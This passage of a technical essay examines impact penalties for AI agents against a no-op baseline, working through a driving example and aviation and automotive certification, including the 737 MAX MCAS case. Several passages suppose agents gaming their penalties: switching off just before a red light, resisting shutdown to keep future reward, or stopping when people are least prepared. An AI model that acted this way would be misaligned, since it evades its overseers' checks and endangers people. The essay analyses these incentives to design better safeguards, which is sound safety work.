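If the designer assumes that people are helpless, a truncated measure misses the harm, because a scraped car is better than a wrecked one. An absolute measure penalizes useful action, and it penalizes safe driving more than the harmful manoeuvre. Changing β can't correct this. Suppose safe driving and the harmful manoeuvre each earn a task reward of 1, and letting go of the wheel earns nothing. The agent's total is then 1 − β for driving safely, 1 − 0.6β for the harmful manoeuvre, and 0 for letting go. The manoeuvre scores highest for any β between zero and about 1.67, and above that the agent does best by letting go.

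Lindner and colleagues warn about this kind of jump. Designers often start with a strong penalty and weaken it step by step until the agent behaves well, but the agent may go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. Their warning is about steps that skip over the right setting, whereas in this example no right setting exists.

If we assume that people respond perfectly when the agent stops acting, safe driving gets no penalty and the manoeuvre gets 0.4, which is the right order. But this baseline overstates the loss, because 28% of these drivers would have crashed without the agent. An agent that uses it will reject some actions whose benefits outweigh their real harm.

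Even with the realistic figure of 28%, an absolute measure penalizes safe driving more than the harmful manoeuvre (third row). If the designer averages outcomes first, safe driving gets the smaller penalty only when the baseline is above 0.8, which means fewer than 20% of drivers fail. Averaging the penalties instead only requires that fewer than half of drivers fail.

In *RLVP* (2026), a policy trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome learned to avoid penalties without accomplishing anything, and its success rate fell to zero on every random seed. The paper calls this the "inaction trap" and recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal, with explicit credit for doing the task in the approved way. Many software agents that fall into this trap are merely useless, but a driving agent that does so stops steering the car.

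### Average the outcomes or the penalties?

The last two rows of the table describe the same drivers, but the truncated penalty for the harmful manoeuvre is 0.12 in one and 0.29 in the other. Averaging outcomes before computing the penalty gives 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12. The other figure comes from computing a penalty for each case and then averaging. The 72% of drivers who would have coped each lose 0.4, and the 28% who would have crashed lose nothing, so the average is 0.72 × 0.4, or about 0.29. The first figure is smaller because it subtracts the gain to drivers who would have crashed from the loss to drivers who would have coped.

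In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm by the case-by-case method. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The second kills a fifth of all patients, and half of those would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The authors prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average outcome. Comparing averages therefore gives the net effect but not the amount of harm.

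Penalizing harm can change decisions considerably. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from a patient's utility, which has the same form as an impact penalty. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, they found that a dose lower than the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%.

Existing impact penalties tend to average over possible outcomes before comparing the results with a baseline. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the attainable utility penalty as the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|, where a₀ is the baseline action and Qᵢ is the expected total reward under one of the reward functions. Each Q is therefore already averaged over any uncertainty about people before the subtraction. Similarly, SafeLife computes how often each square holds each kind of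 cell across the sampled states, and then compares these averages between the two runs.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing how probable each state is given the agent's actions with how probable it is given the baseline. If the designer compares single courses of events instead, everything the agent does will appear to have an enormous impact, because in a chaotic world a tiny change in when one car leaves can alter which cars meet at a junction an hour later. Comparing probabilities averages out disturbances the agent didn't cause.

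But that can also hide serious harm. Suppose 28% of drivers would crash in the baseline, and an agent's plan saves all of them but causes a different 28% to crash. The probability of a crash is 28% either way, so comparing crash probabilities gives no penalty for the crashes the agent causes.

A reasonable compromise is to hold fixed whatever is already true when the two rollouts split, and average over chance events after that. A driver who is already looking at a phone is looking at it in both rollouts, while a later gust of wind gets averaged out. The designer computes a penalty for each driver and then averages over drivers. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a rule with a similar structure, called the Hippocratic principle. For each possible world, it compares the expected result of the user acting alone with that of the AI, counts only the amount by which the AI falls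 short, and then averages over the worlds.

The compromise still leaves some difficult cases. Mole and colleagues found that the same driver's safety margin varies a good deal from one failure to the next, so knowing who the driver is isn't enough to predict whether they will cope with a particular failure.

If the result of the agent's action is also uncertain, the designer needs to know whether the agent and the driver fail on the same trips. Suppose the harmful manoeuvre is really a gamble that ends well 60% of the time and in a crash 40% of the time. The harm is then the share of trips on which the agent crashes and the driver would have coped:

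- 12% if the agent's crashes overlap as much as possible with the driver's
- 29% if they are independent
- 40% if they never overlap

Data on how often each of them crashes can't distinguish these possibilities. Richens and colleagues make the more general point that what would have happened to a particular person depends on how actions cause outcomes, which outcome rates alone don't reveal. Some overlap seems likely on the road, because fog and ice make driving harder for both people and machines.

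### When running the red light becomes the default

So far the agent has made only one decision. When it makes several in a row, a stepwise baseline can make harm the default outcome, even with a perfect forecast. Krakovna, posting as Vika, gives the example of an agent that has to drive along a straight road to point B. Once the agent has accelerated, a noop keeps the car moving at the same speed. Further on is a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing the road. If the agent does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian.

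With inaction rollouts, the agent gets a penalty for that death when it accelerates, because the pedestrian dies in the rollout from the moving car and lives in the rollout from the stationary one. The agent gets this penalty whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, it hits the pedestrian by default, so running the light adds no further penalty.

Suppose the pedestrian's life counts as 1. Under an absolute measure, the agent is penalized β for accelerating and another β if it stops at the light, because a living pedestrian is a departure from the baseline. Under a truncated measure, stopping adds no penalty but delays the reward for reaching B. Under either measure, an agent that has to reach B does better by running the light.

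Krakovna's car has no human driver. Adding one makes the penalty count the harm, but only if the noop is different from holding the speed. Suppose the noop is an announced switch-off, after which 72% of drivers brake in time. The pedestrian then has a 0.72 chance of surviving by default. An agent that stays on, drives through the light and kills the pedestrian reduces that chance to zero, so its penalty is 0.72.

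The agent could still switch itself off just before the light. A noop carries no penalty under a stepwise baseline, even though 28% of drivers would then hit the pedestrian. The agent received a penalty of 0.28 for that risk when it accelerated, and it has no reason to reduce the risk afterwards.

Starting the baseline at the beginning of the trip removes this problem. In that baseline the car never moves and the pedestrian lives, so the agent avoids a penalty by stopping at the light. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) recommends starting the baseline at the beginning for a similar reason. In its version of the open-door example, the wind knocks over a vase inside the house, and a stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, before the vase falls.

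The disadvantage is that offsetting returns, as with the agent that rescued a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna's solution is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. A continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it would lose future reward. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward. In lane-keeping, for example, the agent earns its reward continuously until the trip ends.

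Krakovna also suggested restarting the baseline each time the agent earns a task reward, if such rewards are rare. For a car, that could mean once per trip. But each new baseline would then start with drivers' skill as it is that day, so the comparison would not include any skill they had lost on earlier trips.

### What a baseline is for

The red-light example raises the question of whether a baseline should ever include killing a pedestrian. In the comments under the post, a reader called adamShimi asked whether impact measures could distinguish between good and bad defaults. Krakovna replied that the baseline indicates "what happens by default", not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. She argued that if somebody dies while an agent is undeployed, the death isn't part of the agent's impact.

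The 2020 paper shows why she cares about this. It gives an agent extra reward for keeping possible future tasks within reach. By itself, this reward would lead an agent to take food away from somebody who was about to eat it, because eating the food rules out every future task that needs it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by simulating a second agent that has followed the baseline policy. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both agents can complete it. In a deterministic world the credit is

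γ^max(n, n′)

where n and n′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. If γ is 0.9, the real agent needs five steps and the simulated one needs ten, the credit is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and being faster earns nothing extra. The food is gone in the baseline, so tasks involving food earn no credit and the agent leaves the person alone. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does.

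A baseline that showed what ought to happen would undo this. If the simulated agent prevented every accident, the real agent would be penalized for each accident it failed to prevent, including those it had no part in causing.

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy because of cases like the highway crash. They say that designing safe baselines for continuous control is an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there.

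Part of their complaint is really about a bad forecast. If the simulated agent's car crashes within seconds, every future task that needs the car drops out of the reward, and the real agent has no reason to protect the car. A model of human response restores many of those tasks to the reward without replacing the default with an ideal. It can't restore them when the driver's seat is empty or when the driver would crash anyway.

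Some recent work includes human activity in the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* sets its baseline at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and assumes they would go on improving things. In its example, a grid world in which people gradually move towards a state they like, the baseline is worth about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of that comes from the state they have already reached, and the other 3.7, nearly half, depends on a forecast of the improvements they will still make. An agent that delivers 4.1 therefore falls almost halfway from the baseline to the level the paper treats as catastrophic, which is zero here. If people could no longer improve anything themselves, the baseline would drop to 4.1 and the same agent would match it.

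Krakovna's argument about responsibility is weaker for an agent that is already driving. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a standard treatment with a passer-by who has no duty to treat anyone. The doctor's natural default is to give the treatment, so leaving the patient untreated counts as harm. The passer-by's natural default is not to treat, so the same omission counts as a failure to help. An agent halfway round a bend is in much the same position as the doctor, because the person in the car let go of the wheel when the agent took over.

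Richens and colleagues conclude that no single default suits every case and that whoever asks about harm has to supply one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures harm against a default decision. It shows the extent to which an observer can infer how harmful an AI believes its own decisions to be.

The baseline also has a second function, which Overman and Bayati's method makes explicit. They call the baseline action a "canonical safe fallback". Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score each action the main agent proposes, and the penalty is how far their scores differ from those of the baseline action. The strength of the penalty, λ, changes after every step:

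new λ = old λ + η · (loss − target)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Bad outcomes raise λ, and once λ is high enough the agent always chooses the baseline action. The guarantee that losses will settle at or below the target holds only if the baseline action prevents harm. For example, the baseline action might be to let go of a steering wheel. If 28% of drivers then crash and the target is 5%, each crash raises λ and makes the agent more likely to let go.

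Ordinary impact penalties have a weaker version of this problem, because a noop carries no penalty under a stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives this as a reason for choosing that baseline, and it penalizes only negative effects. With this combination, the penalty misses the harm an agent causes by doing nothing in a moving car with a helpless passenger.

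Krakovna's account is therefore better for identifying what an agent has changed, and Lindner and colleagues are right about what a cautious agent should fall back on. A designer can follow both by measuring impact against the predicted default and including a safe fallback among the agent's actions. The fallback will then usually carry a penalty. Suppose pulling over is worth 0.9 and 28% of drivers would have crashed. If the penalty is calculated for each case and then averaged, pulling over is penalized by 0.07 under a truncated measure and 0.32 under an absolute one, while letting go is not penalized under either. With an absolute measure, the designer would have to exempt the fallback.

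### Replacing the bare noop

Designers have several alternatives to measuring against a bare noop. The table shows each one applied to the same driving example, with penalties averaged case by case. The assumed values are invented.

| Reference | Assumed value | Absolute penalty, safe driving | Truncated penalty, harmful manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare noop | 28% of drivers crash | 0.28 | 0.29 |
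| Expert-designed fallback | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Simple trained policy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Announced handover | 5% of drivers crash | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Person drives throughout | 0.1% of drivers crash | 0.001 | 0.40 |

An expert-designed fallback is a policy that specialists know to be safe, like the minimum-risk manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157. Lindner and colleagues say that designing one can take a long time and isn't always feasible. A fallback may also leave a problem for somebody else, as the stalled Waymos did in San Francisco, so its value depends on what happens after the car stops. Because the fallback doesn't need the driver, the penalty is the same whether the driver is competent or has forgotten how to drive, so an agent could make people completely dependent on it without changing its penalty.

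Alexander Turner suggested a less demanding substitute in the comments under Krakovna's post. He would train a "dumber" inaction policy to represent what normally happens, and use it for the stepwise baseline at each state. The agent would then improve on that policy. The designer has to train and test a second policy, and the agent can copy that policy's faults without penalty. If the simple policy drives so badly that its value is only 0.5, a truncated measure gives the harmful manoeuvre no penalty.

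If the simple policy is very good, the agent can get a penalty for harmless driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes a related criticism of a definition of reward hacking that lets the designer choose any reference policy. An agent can do worse than a good reference policy without causing damage, and comparing it with only one reference doesn't show how serious the shortfall is.

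Turner also liked the idea of comparing with the current state, which adamShimi had raised, because a dead pedestrian is a much bigger change from the present than a braking car. But he thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is currently on and able to stay on, so letting somebody switch it off would count as a very large change.

In an announced handover, the baseline system issues a takeover request and keeps driving until the person takes over or the warning period ends. Approved automated cars normally stop this way, and people cope with it much better than with a silent failure. The designer needs takeover data for the particular system and rollouts that include the whole warning period. However, this baseline will overestimate how well people would cope whenever the real stop would be silent. It may also encourage the agent to hand over too often,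 for example at every difficult junction, because handing over carries no penalty. A separate penalty for each handover would discourage this, but if it were too high, the agent would keep driving when it should hand over.

Kosoy's always-delegate reference value goes further, with the person doing the whole job. This fits the worry behind impact penalties well, since few people would want an agent that does worse than they would themselves. It also removes the need to model takeover times, because the person drives throughout.

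To estimate the reference, the designer needs data on people doing the job unaided, which become harder to find as automation spreads. Ordinary drivers rarely crash on any one trip, so the reference is close to the perfect-takeover assumption and overstates what people would lose if the system stopped suddenly. If people can't do the task at all, the reference fails in the opposite direction. For example, an owner can't fly a quadcopter by setting each motor by hand, so an agent that crashed it every day would do no worse than the reference.

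Being able to choose among these references also lets operators cheat. A contract that fixes the no-op in advance, as in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, should also fix the human response model. Otherwise, an operator whose agent is subject to a truncated measure can reduce the agent's penalties by assuming that drivers are helpless. Under an absolute measure, the operator of a safe car can reduce its penalties by assuming that drivers are perfect.

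## Checking the assumed response before relying on it

Writing a human response model into a contract stops an operator from adjusting it later, but the model can still be wrong. Aircraft and car engineers have faced this problem for decades. They can't prevent every failure, so they rely on the pilot or driver to handle some, and they have to justify this reliance to a regulator or assessor.

### Three seconds in cruise, one second on approach

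The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives figures for autopilot failures in Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). Manufacturers don't have to follow the circular, but it describes one method the FAA will accept for meeting the regulations. The FAA lists the current version, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*, as active.

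In a test under the 2014 text, testers introduce a fault, the pilot recognises its effects, a reaction delay passes, and the pilot recovers. The delay starts at recognition, which may come some time after the fault. After a "hardover", in which the autopilot suddenly pushes a control to its limit, testers should normally allow at least one second for recognition. After a "slowover", in which the aircraft drifts gradually off its path, the pilot recognises the problem when the instruments or an alert show the deviation. The FAA warns that a sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a long time.

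| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition | Earliest recovery after a hardover |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 2 s |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None | 1 s |
| Pilot already steering through the autopilot | None | 1 s |

The test pilot has to wait out the delay before starting to recover. The wait is longer in cruise because the FAA assumes pilots watch less closely during that phase. Testers also introduce the fault at the worst combination of weight, balance, speed and altitude.

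Whether an autopilot passes can depend on the assumed pilot delay. Suppose a hardover occurs during a 30-degree turn and rolls the aircraft another ten degrees each second. With one second for recognition and one for reaction, the bank reaches 50 degrees, within the FAA's 60-degree limit for this test. If the pilot takes a second and a half longer, the bank reaches 65 degrees and exceeds the limit.

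In a response model, π and w are both zero here, and F(t) jumps from zero to one when the delay ends. The regulation behind the circular (available on eCFR) likewise assumes that the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". This is a fair way to compare autopilots, since the assumed pilot is the same for every design, but it doesn't measure how often real pilots would fail. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, for example, 15 of 16 pilots followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off.

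Better numbers would be hard to find. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the research for the FAA and concluded that the more specific a finding is, such as a response time in seconds, the less it applies elsewhere. Experts would always have to interpret such a finding for the system in question. The driving studies support this, since people take longer to respond when they have more time.

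### What share of drivers could cope?

Car engineers who follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, don't assume a fixed delay. They classify each hazard by its controllability, which is the share of drivers or other people involved who could avoid harm:

- C0: controllable in general
- C1: at least 99% could avoid harm
- C2: at least 90% could
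- C3: fewer than 90% could

They combine this class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to get a safety level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. For a life-threatening fault in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to C and C1 to B. If they are optimistic about drivers, they can therefore use less reliable hardware and software.

Engineers can also lower the requirements by describing the situation in more detail. A steering failure on a bend is fairly common, but a steering failure on a wet bend at dusk behind a lorry is rare, so it gets a lower exposure rating. The designer of a response model could likewise divide stops into so many special cases that none seems to matter.

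ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a driver-assistance system can surprise its driver even when it is working as designed, for instance because its sensors misread the road. The standard also assumes a driver in good condition, so a value of π from a test based on it leaves out people who are drunk or half asleep.

Engineers test a class by putting ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system into the hazardous situation, usually in a simulator or on a test track. A driver who avoids the crash passes. An industry code of practice accepts 20 valid trials with no failures as support for C2.

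### What 20 out of 20 proves

If a share p of drivers can control the failure, the chance that 20 drivers all do so is p²⁰. The 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

So 20 successes in 20 trials are good evidence that at least 86% of drivers can cope. As many as 14% might not, although C2 allows no more than 10%. The number of trials needed to show a given p, if nobody fails, is

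n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

which gives 29 for 90% and 299 for 99%. The table also shows how likely a design is to pass each test, depending on how many drivers would really fail.

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower bound | Chance of passing if 5% fail | If 1% fail | If 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 29 | 90% | 23% | 75% | 97% |
| 299 | 99% | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
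| 2,995 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |

A bad design can easily pass a small test. Large tests can also reject good designs. For example, if exactly 1% of drivers would fail, the design belongs in C1 but has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. According to the code of practice, proving C1 statistically takes too much work, and engineers commonly use expert judgement to decide between C1, the more favourable class, and C2.

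With 19 successes in 20, the lower bound drops to 78%, and showing 90% despite one failure takes 46 trials, so it is tempting to change the design slightly and start again. Suppose a company tests ten designs, each of which 14% of drivers can't control. Each design has about a 5% chance of passing a 20-driver test, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Anyone judging a passing result therefore needs to know about the other nine tests.

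The calculation also requires 20 different drivers. If one driver in ten never responds and the rest always do, testing 20 drivers once each will produce 20 successes only 12% of the time. Testing two drivers ten times each will produce 20 successes 81% of the time, because only two drivers have to be ones who respond.

How precisely a designer needs to know the rate at which drivers fail depends on how the estimate will be used. In the previous section's example, a safe trip was worth 1, a crash 0 and a harmful manoeuvre 0.6. If between 0% and 14% of drivers fail, the truncated penalty for the manoeuvre lies between 0.34 and 0.40, so a sample of 20 drivers is probably enough to compute it. That sample is far too small if the designer wants to use "let go and leave it to the driver" as a safe fallback, because as many as one handover in seven might end in a crash.

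### What Boeing tested and what the crews faced

These statistics assume that the test reproduces what people will face, but testing for the Boeing 737 MAX didn't do this. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five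 seconds later.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy forces on the control column and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance (in documents other than the autopilot circular). Boeing relied on them to classify unintended MCAS operation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this classification determined the safety requirements for the design.

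Boeing did test how pilots would respond, using an engineering simulator to move the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore didn't simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor or the other effects of that fault.

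On the real flights, the faulty sensor set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew got a general caution alert as well. The crews faced several apparent problems at once, each with a different checklist, while the simulator pilots had only one problem to diagnose.

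Three crews faced this, and they responded differently. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They countered several MCAS movements, noticed the pattern and switched off the stabiliser's motor. The captain switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew completed the flight by trimming manually, with the stick shaker going throughout.

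The crew of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but only partly corrected the last few movements. The Ethiopian Airlines captain began to correct the first movement about three seconds after it ended, and the crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was on again. MCAS activated five seconds later. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive saying the switches should stay off for the rest of the flight.

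All three crews reacted and trimmed in the right direction. A study that recorded only the first correct control movement would have counted all three as successes.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make Boeing redo the relevant MAX assessments, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to require the same of other airliner manufacturers and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. Its other recommendations called for proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots, rules requiring manufacturers to use those methods, and cockpit systems that show pilots what to do first. Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash had repeated all seven of the NTSB's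 recommendations.

### A system that acted wrongly

MCAS acted wrongly and kept undoing the pilots' corrections. An agent that has stopped acting doesn't counteract the person who takes over, so these flights are not a sound basis for estimating how many people fail after a noop. Three flights with the same rare fault would be too few anyway.

The flaw in the test does carry over to driving experiments. An experimenter who switches a driving system off with a hidden button, while everything else in the car works, is also testing a shutdown without the fault that would normally cause it. On the road, the system might stop because a camera has failed, and the same failure could disable the emergency braking and fill the dashboard with warnings.

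Whether that makes the hidden button a bad test depends on how the designer will use the result. A noop in an impact penalty usually happens while every sensor is working, so a clean switch-off may be the right thing to test. But if the designer is counting on people to rescue the system when it breaks, the test needs to include the fault that would break it. The designer can't use a single value of π for both purposes.

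### What regulators have changed since

The firmest changes were made to the 737 MAX itself. When the aircraft returned to service, Canada's regulator required a switch that lets pilots silence the stick shaker when it goes off falsely, because it judged that the constant noise and vibration affected their ability to fly safely, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). The switch lets pilots stop a distraction that Boeing had left out of its simulator test.

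Congress then made a similar change compulsory in the United States as part of a compromise in December 2022. The new law requires a crew alerting system with certain functions, but only in airliner designs submitted for approval on or after 27 December 2020. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, lawmakers let the MAX 7 and MAX 10 keep their older alerting systems. In return, Boeing must pay to give every MAX an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

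Under the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), new aircraft must have the changes starting one year after the MAX 10's approval, and all MAX aircraft must have them to fly starting three years after it. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft approved under the full requirements of a 2020 law that calls for more evaluation of human factors. The FAA (2026) says it approved the MAX 7 in August, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts.

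Changes to how manufacturers check their assumptions are less specific. The FAA (2022) published a committee's advice to test multiple failures, use the skills crews can be expected to have, and check safety assessments against feedback from airlines. It replied that it would evaluate its existing rules and standards. In August 2024 it issued a rule meant to make safety assessments "more comprehensive and consistent", in the words of NIST, the US standards agency. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), updates a 1988 circular that the NTSB had criticised for letting manufacturers assume correct responses without clear directions on multiple alerts.

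Industry groups have supplied some of the detail. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a method for anticipating crew errors, and *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), guidance on which pilots should take part in tests.

Regulators still rely on assumptions about pilots. In October 2026, the FAA decided that a fault in the MAX's navigation software, which affects some abandoned landings, posed no safety risk. According to *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software* (Brooks, 2026), one reason was that "pilots retain full control of the aircraft". That may well be right, since this fault doesn't push the nose down. But pilots in full control may still not know where to go. Some of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing.

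### A checklist for a response model

A designer who receives a response model, or an auditor who has to approve one, can ask six questions about the evidence behind it.

| Question | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Did each person face an unannounced stop for the first time? | Practised people take over about a second sooner, and people who expect a stop watch for it |
| Do the participants resemble the people who will depend on the system? | Test pilots and engineers know more and pay closer attention |
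| Did the trial include the alerts and other effects that would come with a real stop? | People solve one clear problem instead of several confusing ones |
| Do the results count people who never responded, and those who crashed? | The average describes only the people who coped |
| Did the researchers report the whole distribution? | A mean hides the slow responses that cause most of the harm |
| Have they repeated the test as people came to rely on the system? | The model describes people who still have skills that users have since lost |

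Meeting these requirements takes many participants. Each person can do a first-time trial only once, so 299 trials need 299 people. Even a complete distribution of response times can miss the slowest people if the sample is small. With 20 drivers, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the slowest 5% of the population.

Retesting needs still more people. Suppose 5% of users fail to respond when a system is new, and a year later the operator wants to know if this has risen to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 435 people in each test. Each test should use different people, because anyone who took part in the first has had practice. Data from ordinary operation would also help. Cardosi and colleagues recommended that the FAA explore collecting anonymised data on pilots' performance after it has approved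 a design.

Retesting can also weaken an impact penalty. Suppose the share of drivers who fail rises from 28% to 50% because they have come to depend on the agent. If the designer updates the baseline, the truncated penalty for the harmful manoeuvre falls from 0.29 to 0.20, so the agent gets more freedom because people have become less able to replace it. The designer should use the new figure to predict what happens if the agent stops today, but keep the old one and count the difference as part of the agent's impact.

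A good way to test a whole model is to write down its predictions before the trial. If the model predicts that 13% of people won't respond and 14 out of 50 don't, the chance of 14 or more under the model is about 0.4%. If the designer adjusts π afterwards to fit the same 50 people, the model will match their results perfectly, but the match won't test the model.

### Switching a system off to see what happens

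The most direct test is to withdraw the system from people who depend on it, without telling them when. This is hard to reconcile with informed consent, because a driver who knows that the automated steering will stop this afternoon will keep both hands on the wheel. Researchers can ask volunteers to agree to unspecified events and explain everything afterwards. A long test period also helps, since someone who agreed to one stop within six months will probably no longer expect it by the third month. Neither measure obtains consent from other road users, whom the test may also put at risk.

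A test large enough to rule out a given failure rate would produce about three failures if that were the true rate. With 299 drivers and a 1% failure rate, the expected number of failures is 2.99, and with 29 drivers and a 10% rate it is 2.9. On a public road, those failures could be crashes, so a tester needs a simulator, a test track with soft obstacles, or a backup that takes control at the last moment when a collision can still be avoided.

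A backup lets the tester safely count the people who didn't act in time. It has to stay secret, because drivers who know about it may wait for it. Since it ends the trial early, the tester can't find out whether a late driver would have swerved into another car.

When an office or a clinic loses a system, the harm usually builds up more slowly, so a short withdrawal may be acceptable. But if 200 people lose a fifth of their output for a day, the office loses 40 working days. Withdrawing the system from ten randomly chosen people loses only two, but those ten can get help from colleagues who still have it. The smaller test will therefore overestimate how well people find substitutes in a real outage, when everybody needs help at once.

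In medicine, switching off a system as a test could harm patients who would have benefited from it. But never switching it off could harm later patients if doctors lose skill without anyone noticing and the system then fails. The Polish colonoscopy clinics already did some examinations without AI, so a comparison didn't require switching it off specially. Planned days without a system are easier to defend when there is real doubt about whether it helps. If staff know about those days in advance, the results show how well people work unaided, but not whether they would notice a silent failure.

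Operators can also learn from stops that happen anyway, such as outages and maintenance, if they record every one, including those nobody responded to. This adds no risk, but severe stops may be too rare to study, and they tend to come at difficult moments. A few deliberate withdrawals at random times would correct for this timing. The operator should choose those times, not the agent. An agent subject to a truncated measure would get lower penalties if people appeared helpless, so it could benefit from stopping when they were least prepared.

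Regular withdrawals also change the people being tested, since occasionally handing a task back seems to keep them more alert. A response model estimated from such a programme describes users who know that the system sometimes stops. If the operator ends the withdrawals, it will have to estimate the model again.
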